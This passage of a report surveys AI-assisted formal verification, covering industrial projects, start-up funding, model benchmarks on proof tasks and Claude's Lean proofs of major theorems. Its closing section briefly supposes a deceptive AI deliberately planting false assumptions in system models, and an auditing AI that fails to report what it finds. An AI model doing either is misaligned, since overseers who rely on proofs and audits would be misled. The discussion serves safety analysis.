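The zerocopy team is building a tool called Anneal that lets programmers write Lean specifications inside those comments. Aeneas then translates the code so that someone can prove it meets the specifications. Where an unsafe operation is too opaque for Aeneas to translate, the programmer can state its precondition and postcondition as an axiom, which enlarges the trusted base. The team designed Anneal for AI agents, and in a demonstration, Google's agent Antigravity wrote a piece of unsafe Rust and proved it sound.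 It is unclear from the slides how much of zerocopy has a proof or whether any release depends on one.

| Software | What the proofs cover | In production? | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SymCrypt | Rust code for ML-KEM and SHA-3 | Windows preview builds | Helps with specifications, proofs and repairs |
| Cedar | Lean model; tests link it to the Rust code | Yes | Main proofs predate capable agents |
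| Cedar analysis service | Lean model; tests link it to the Rust code | Yes | Torlak credits reusable lemmas for the low effort |
| zerocopy | Amount not stated | Not stated | Wrote code and proof in a demonstration |

SymCrypt is the only one of the four in which AI is known to have helped prove code that is on its way to ordinary users.

### What investors have paid for

Start-ups that sell AI verification have raised at least $565 million, which shows what investors expect. So far, these companies have published much less about verified industrial software than about mathematics.

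Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $1.6 billion, when it had about 20 employees, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026). It trained its prover on mathematics and then reported high scores on a benchmark for verifying code. Its main results since then have also been in mathematics. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how Axiom's agents turned a 7,654-page reference work on algebra and geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean. Keeping so many definitions consistent is relevant experience for large software projects, but software, unlike a textbook, can change every week and run on faulty hardware.

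Harmonic has raised $295 million, according to Inc. Russia. Its prover Aristotle now accepts programs in C and chip designs in Verilog, and chip makers including Nvidia, whose venture arm has invested in Harmonic, are testing it. Soni reports in *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* that researchers used Aristotle to find critical bugs in PHP, a language behind many websites, though this does not show that no bugs remain. The fusion laboratory DIII-D gave Aristotle a research paper and 254 words of instructions, and says that four hours later it had a new version of part of its reactor control software. Soni does not say which properties Aristotle proved or whether the laboratory uses the new code to run its reactor.

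Logical Intelligence makes a prover called Aleph. The clearest industrial use of Aleph and Aristotle comes from another company, Runtime Verification. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes using both provers on production Rust code for cryptography. The work began as a project with the Ethereum Foundation, and Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* lists the libraries Plonky3 and RISC Zero among its targets. These libraries help a computer prove to others that it carried out a calculation correctly, and a bug in one step could make all those proofs worthless without anyone noticing.

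&Truth has raised $70 million, and its chief scientist is Ilya Sergey, who directed the Move proof. Inc. Russia also reports that a researcher who joined &Truth in August had earlier built a tool that verified Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar task had taken three specialists five months. That would be a large saving, but the report doesn't specify exactly what the tool proved or whether the half-day included writing the specification. The work also predates the researcher's arrival at &Truth, so it is weak evidence of what the company's customers will get.

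### TLA+, Quint and the gap between design and code

Many companies that want more assurance than testing provides check a design instead of proving the code correct. TLA+ is the best-known language for this. A design in TLA+ describes the states a system can be in and the steps it can take, and a model checker tries every sequence of steps to see whether any breaks a rule. The number of states limits how large a system it can check. If each server in a system can be in 10 states, three servers have 1,000 combinations and five have 100,000.

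Thoughtworks' *Technology Radar* (2026) sorts tools into "Adopt", "Trial", "Assess" and "Caution". The November edition puts both TLA+ and Quint under "Assess". Quint is based on the same logic as TLA+, but its syntax resembles that of an ordinary programming language, so people can more easily review specifications written by an AI agent. Thoughtworks describes both as part of a wider move towards combining several ways of checking software, and recommends using formal methods selectively on the most critical components. The Radar is one consultancy's opinion and does not measure how many people use each tool. However, the firm works with many companies' software, and it does not yet advise clients to use even these lighter methods routinely.

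A correct design does not guarantee a correct program. The database company MongoDB has a TLA+ model of how its servers copy data to one another. A write counts as committed once most servers have it, and the model checker confirms that no committed write is lost. If a programmer mistakenly marks a write as committed when only one server has it, users can lose data even though the design is correct. MongoDB therefore has to test separately whether its code follows the model.

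*The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026), an essay by a TLA+ practitioner, explains why few companies check their code against a formal model of its design. Engineers can generate tests from the model, or record what the program does and check the record against the model, but both methods are very laborious unless the program was designed for them from the start. The only such programs the essay names are the databases FoundationDB and TigerBeetle. Model checking has offered perhaps 80% of the confidence of a full proof for 20% of the effort. The essay predicts that AI will end this advantage by making designs easy to prove correct, and that engineers will then care most about connecting a design to running code. SymCrypt's engineers avoid this problem by translating the code itself into Lean.

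### Counting users

The Lean project reports more than 250,000 installations of its editor extensions and more than 9,000 GitHub repositories that depend on Lean. Both numbers include use by mathematicians and students, and some installations may be from people who tried Lean only briefly. Quint's GitHub stars rose 64%, from 892 in March 2025 to 1,464 in June 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms. The list of 19 projects on Quint's website is more informative, because each project has a written specification, while adding a star takes one click. Nearly all of the projects are connected with blockchains, where a bug can cause a large, sudden financial loss.

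These counts and the Google searches that Gavran reported are consistent with growing interest. They do not measure how many companies would hold back a release when a proof fails, as Amazon does with Cedar.

### Why use can lag behind cost

Users bear much of the cost of bugs, as Kleppmann noted, and his comparison of costs can take this into account. Let *B* be the expected cost of the bugs that a proof would prevent, *s* the share of it that the developer bears, and *R* whatever buyers or certifiers would pay or save the developer for having the proof. A developer who looks only at money will then verify a program if

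total cost of verification < *s*·*B* + *R*.

Suppose a program's bugs would cost society $1 million, of which the developer would bear 5%, or $50,000. Verification costs $200,000, including $60,000 for writing and reviewing the specification. Society would gain from verification, but the developer would lose money. If AI made everything except the specification free, the developer would still lose $10,000. If buyers also paid $20,000 more for verified software, the developer would gain $10,000. The cost of verification can therefore fall a long way with no visible effect on its use, and use can then rise quickly after a small further change.

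Microsoft and Amazon are in a better position to benefit from verification than this hypothetical developer. They run much of their software themselves, so they bear more of the damage from bugs, and one verified library protects many products. Cryptography and access control also have short, clear specifications.

Much business software has no complete definition of correct behaviour. An online shop could prove that it charges each customer the sum of the listed prices, but not that its recommendations are good or its pages are easy to use. Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, told the newspaper that "You can't always specify what it means for computer code to be correct." The report gives the example of social media services, which must handle the unpredictable behaviour of millions of users. For software like this, *B* may be large, but a proof would prevent only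 a small part of it.

*R* is often close to zero. If a certifier demands the same tests and documents with or without a proof, the developer has to pay for both. Verifying seL4 cost much less per line than conventional certification at a high level, but developers of other systems did not switch to proofs in large numbers. One likely reason is that their customers needed the certificate, which a proof alone does not provide. Audits can also delay updates. According to Inc. Russia, Apple has verified a cryptographic library but has to be conservative about updating it because the audits take so long. AI could help here if it repaired proofs as quickly as it did for xv6.

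### What would count as mainstream

A survey could settle much of this if it drew a random sample of commercial software teams, including many outside cryptography, access control and blockchains, and repeated the same questions every year:

- **Releases:** What share of teams hold back a release if a proof fails?
- **Coverage:** What share of the code they ship has a proof, and is it a proof of full correctness or only of memory safety?
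- **People:** How many of the proofs come from teams without a verification specialist?
- **Survival:** What share of proofs are still valid a year later, after the code has changed?
- **Reward:** How many contracts or certificates accept a proof in place of other evidence?

The first question matters most, because a team that delays a release for a proof values the proof more than releasing on time. No threshold is obviously right, but verification would still be a speciality if one team in a hundred answered yes, and ordinary practice if a third did.

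## What the forecasts assume about AI capability

Kleppmann's forecast of fully automated proofs and Galois's forecast of effort measured in "person-days" both assume that AI can do much more than prove a lemma someone else has stated. Verifying a new system takes at least six skills, and the forecasts do not all rely on the same ones.

| Skill | Example from the division program | Who assumes that AI has it or soon will |
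|---|---|---|
| Proving a given lemma | Showing that a pass of the loop preserves the invariant | Every forecaster |
| Breaking a theorem into lemmas | Choosing the four steps of the argument | Tegmark and Omohundro, whose estimate of search time needs good intermediate statements |
| Inventing invariants | Thinking of *a* = *q*·*b* + *r* and *r* ≥ 0 | Kleppmann, for full automation; de Moura, who says capability is no longer the barrier |
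| Writing specifications | Remembering the clause *r* < *b* | Dalrymple and colleagues, for replacing legacy code |
| Building system models | Deciding whether *q* and *r* are unbounded integers or 32-bit words | Ammann, for physical systems, with a person in charge |
| Keeping a long project coherent | Not needed for a single loop | Galois, and anyone who expects AI to verify a kernel in days |

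Kleppmann and de Moura leave specifications to people, so an AI that writes bad specifications does not refute what they say about proofs.

### The same lemmas with different models

Kan and colleagues ran three models on the same 40 lemmas from one file of Iris with the same harness, so the differences in results show how much the task depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each proved all 40. Opus proved 72.5% of them on the first attempt, never needed more than three retries and finished in under two hours. Kimi, an openly available model, proved 55% on the first attempt, needed up to 24 retries and took about seven times as long. DeepSeek needed a similar number of retries to Kimi but used two to three times as many tokens.

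The conditions may have favoured Opus, because all three models ran inside Claude Code, which Anthropic also makes, and Kimi's time depended partly on the service that hosted it. But these 40 lemmas have short proofs, and elsewhere in the library the open model often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries. Opus proved those lemmas and wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines. The paper gives no counts for the long proofs, so the size of this gap is unknown.

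Zhou and colleagues ran RAIN ten times on each of 100 theorems with three models. The costs are averages over theorems that both RAIN and a competing agent proved at least once.

| Model | Theorems proved within ten attempts | Successful attempts | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 92.7% | $0.52 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 94% | 89.8% | $0.014 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 55% | 36.7% | Not available |

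GPT-5.4 cost about 36 times as much per attempt as DeepSeek-v4-flash and proved one more theorem in a hundred. Proving theorems like these cheaply no longer requires the strongest models.

Qwen succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at 55 theorems and failed all 450 attempts at the other 45. Bad luck does not explain this pattern. If all the theorems had been equally hard for Qwen and its attempts had been independent, its overall success rate of 36.7% would have let it prove about 99% of them (1 − 0.633^10) within ten attempts. More attempts at those 45 would probably have achieved little, whereas a better model proved nearly all of them.

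These results also bear on de Moura's claim that platform readiness is now the barrier. Replacing Claude Code with RAIN raised Qwen's success rate per attempt from 24.2% to 36.7%, but replacing Qwen with DeepSeek-v4-flash raised it to 89.8%. For the weakest model, capability was clearly the main barrier. Neither change would matter much for GPT-5.4, which succeeded in 92.7% of attempts with RAIN and 94.7% with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. De Moura's claim therefore fits the best models of 2026, at least on short proofs. It had become true only recently, since he wrote in his March 2026 slides that Claude's proof about zlib "was not expected to be possible yet". All these runs used Rocq, so they do not test whether Lean would have been a better platform.

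### An old method with a newer model

Zhou and colleagues also reran an older system, Cobblestone, which divides a theorem into smaller goals by a fixed procedure. Its designers had reported that it proved about 44% of 100 theorems from a collection called PnVRocqLib. With DeepSeek-v4-flash and a 90-minute limit per theorem, Cobblestone proved 38 (53.5%) of the 71 theorems it could process. RAIN proved 68 of the same 71 with the same model and a 30-minute limit.

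The newer model added about 10 percentage points, and letting it choose its own approach added another 42. The 10-point figure is rough because Cobblestone could not process 29 of the theorems in the rerun. In Yao's results on the Lean vericoding tasks, most of the improvement likewise came from reasoning, search tools and more attempts. A forecast that extrapolated from one model to the next under a fixed procedure would have missed most of the progress.

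Differences between models were larger when the task also required invariants and lemmas. In Vero's code-and-proof mode, GPT-5.5 completed more than three times as many repositories as either Claude model, but hardly any at medium reasoning effort. Forecasts about whole programs therefore depend on strong models and a lot of compute, even if cheap models can prove most single lemmas.

The evidence is mixed on how much the choice of model affects the quality of specifications. The choice mattered a great deal on the contest problems in Verus-SpecGym. But among the specifications that researchers could classify for the 903 faulty C programs, GPT-5.5 wrote only 13 more faithful ones than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

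### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. The proof took about six weeks and had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). It is more than ten times as long as the xv6 development.

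The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result after four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained it, and experts had vetted it.
2. **The files compile.** Dozens of people compiled them and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The files prove that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib.
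4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof.

The last check needed several programs because any one of them may have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had described a bug that made stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 display a bogus proof as checked. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

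Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an inert export, so malicious code in the Lean files could not interfere. This helps provable safety, which needs a checker that an untrusted AI cannot deceive.

The proof has since become much shorter. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the compact version and found no errors. Mathematicians are still trying to understand the argument, and Rubinstein's incomplete account of it is 265 pages long. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the problem, according to International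 Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

### What the length shows

The compact version is more than 200 times shorter than the original and less than half as long as seL4's two main proofs, though lines of Lean and Isabelle are not strictly comparable. The original's 17 million lines were therefore a poor measure of how hard the theorem is, but they do show that Claude can produce an enormous proof whose parts fit together.

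ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how the proof shrank. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest built up the mathematics it needed, much of which Mathlib lacked. Volunteers tried deleting everything the main theorem did not use, but they could remove at most 8%, and their version never compiled. Sernau and Claude instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries and divided it up again. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the Lean code, while people gave directions and advice.

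The shorter proof is also faster to check. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine. If Claude could also shorten software proofs, checking them would take less time, but nobody knows whether they would shrink nearly as much.

Alpöge directed the early work, starting from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. This account of who did what comes from an employee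 of the company that sells Claude, and the checkers confirm only the proof.

An earlier project shows more clearly how agents keep such a long proof coherent. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes them as working "largely autonomously". The agents divided the work into "cards", each containing one theorem statement and, once the system had accepted a proof, that proof. A shared graph, described in a longer Anthropic report, recorded how the cards depended on one another. Lean lets an agent use a proved theorem without rereading its proof, so no agent had to keep millions of lines in view. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

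Claude did not have to discover a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because Andrew Wiles had published one in 1995. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to formalise the proof, says we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's formalisation. The formalisation is more informative about verifying code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect programmers to have an informal argument for why their code works, and Claude has now turned one very long informal argument into thousands of lemmas and proved them all.

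### What mathematics lacks

Mathematics and software verification use the same proof assistants, and both need long chains of lemmas. An AI that can prove lemmas and coordinate thousands of them in mathematics should therefore be better at doing the same in software. The other skills are much less related to the Riemann proof.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has a tiny specification, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already stated the hypothesis formally in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (pengowray) shows that two of the 175,187 files contain everything the proof claims. By contrast, a reader of xv6's console theorem has to understand thousands of lines of definitions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had no vetted library from which to take a statement of what their kernel should do.

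The Riemann proof also needs no model of a machine, whereas a proof about software may have to account for integer overflow, power loss and reordered disk requests. Alpöge and Claude could take any route to the theorem, and Sernau could replace an awkward part of the argument with a different one. A team that verifies existing code has to explain why that particular code works, or discover that it does not. The Riemann hypothesis is also fixed, while a kernel changes and its proof has to change with it.

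### From verified software to AI systems

Provable safety would need all six skills on a large scale, and for most of them the hardest successes have depended on experts.

| Skill | Results with little or no expert direction | Results that needed experts |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a given lemma | Iris, RustBelt and reglang | None of the hardest cases so far |
| Breaking a theorem into lemmas | Many Vero repositories; Fermat's Last Theorem, from a published proof | xv6's file system |
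| Inventing invariants | Some of Vero's small programs | xv6's locks and shared memory |
| Writing specifications | Contest problems, with many errors | Cryptographic standards for SymCrypt |
| Building system models | None | Linux for SafeJIT, with errors that a later audit exposed |
| Keeping a long project coherent | Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic | xv6 and SafeJIT |

All of these results concern mathematics or conventional programs. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for AI systems also depends on extracting algorithms from trained neural networks. Tegmark's example was binary addition, for which programmers could already write both the code and the specification. A more convincing demonstration would use a network that does something programmers cannot code by hand, such as recognising pedestrians in photographs. Even if someone extracted readable code from that network, verifying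 it would require a specification that defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and an AI that proves lemmas faster would not supply that definition.

Progress may also be slower on skills that no program can check. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI and expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That includes proofs, because a checker accepts or rejects each one. Specifications are only partly testable, since tests can expose some faults but only people can say what they want.

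Models of the physical world are harder to test than proofs or models of a computer. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could compare their hardware models with an emulator and real processors, which follow a written standard and give an exact answer at once, but they still had to correct serious errors. Human cells follow no written standard, and experiments on them are slow and give inexact measurements. Ammann's proposed rule for viruses would need such experiments for a great many pairs of proteins, no matter how quickly an AI could prove the theorem that follows from them.

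The safety plan also has to work if the AI is deceptive. The unrealistic assumptions in Claude's model of Linux for SafeJIT were apparently mistakes, but a deceptive AI could introduce such assumptions on purpose. Ebner's remedy, an audit by an agent based on another model, works only if that agent is competent and reports what it finds.

The verified firewall that Dalrymple proposed for power grids avoids most of these problems, because a firewall is ordinary software. Its proof requires a model of the computer and the messages it receives, but not of the grid. Such a proof could establish that no unauthorised command gets through, but not that the authorised commands will keep the grid stable.
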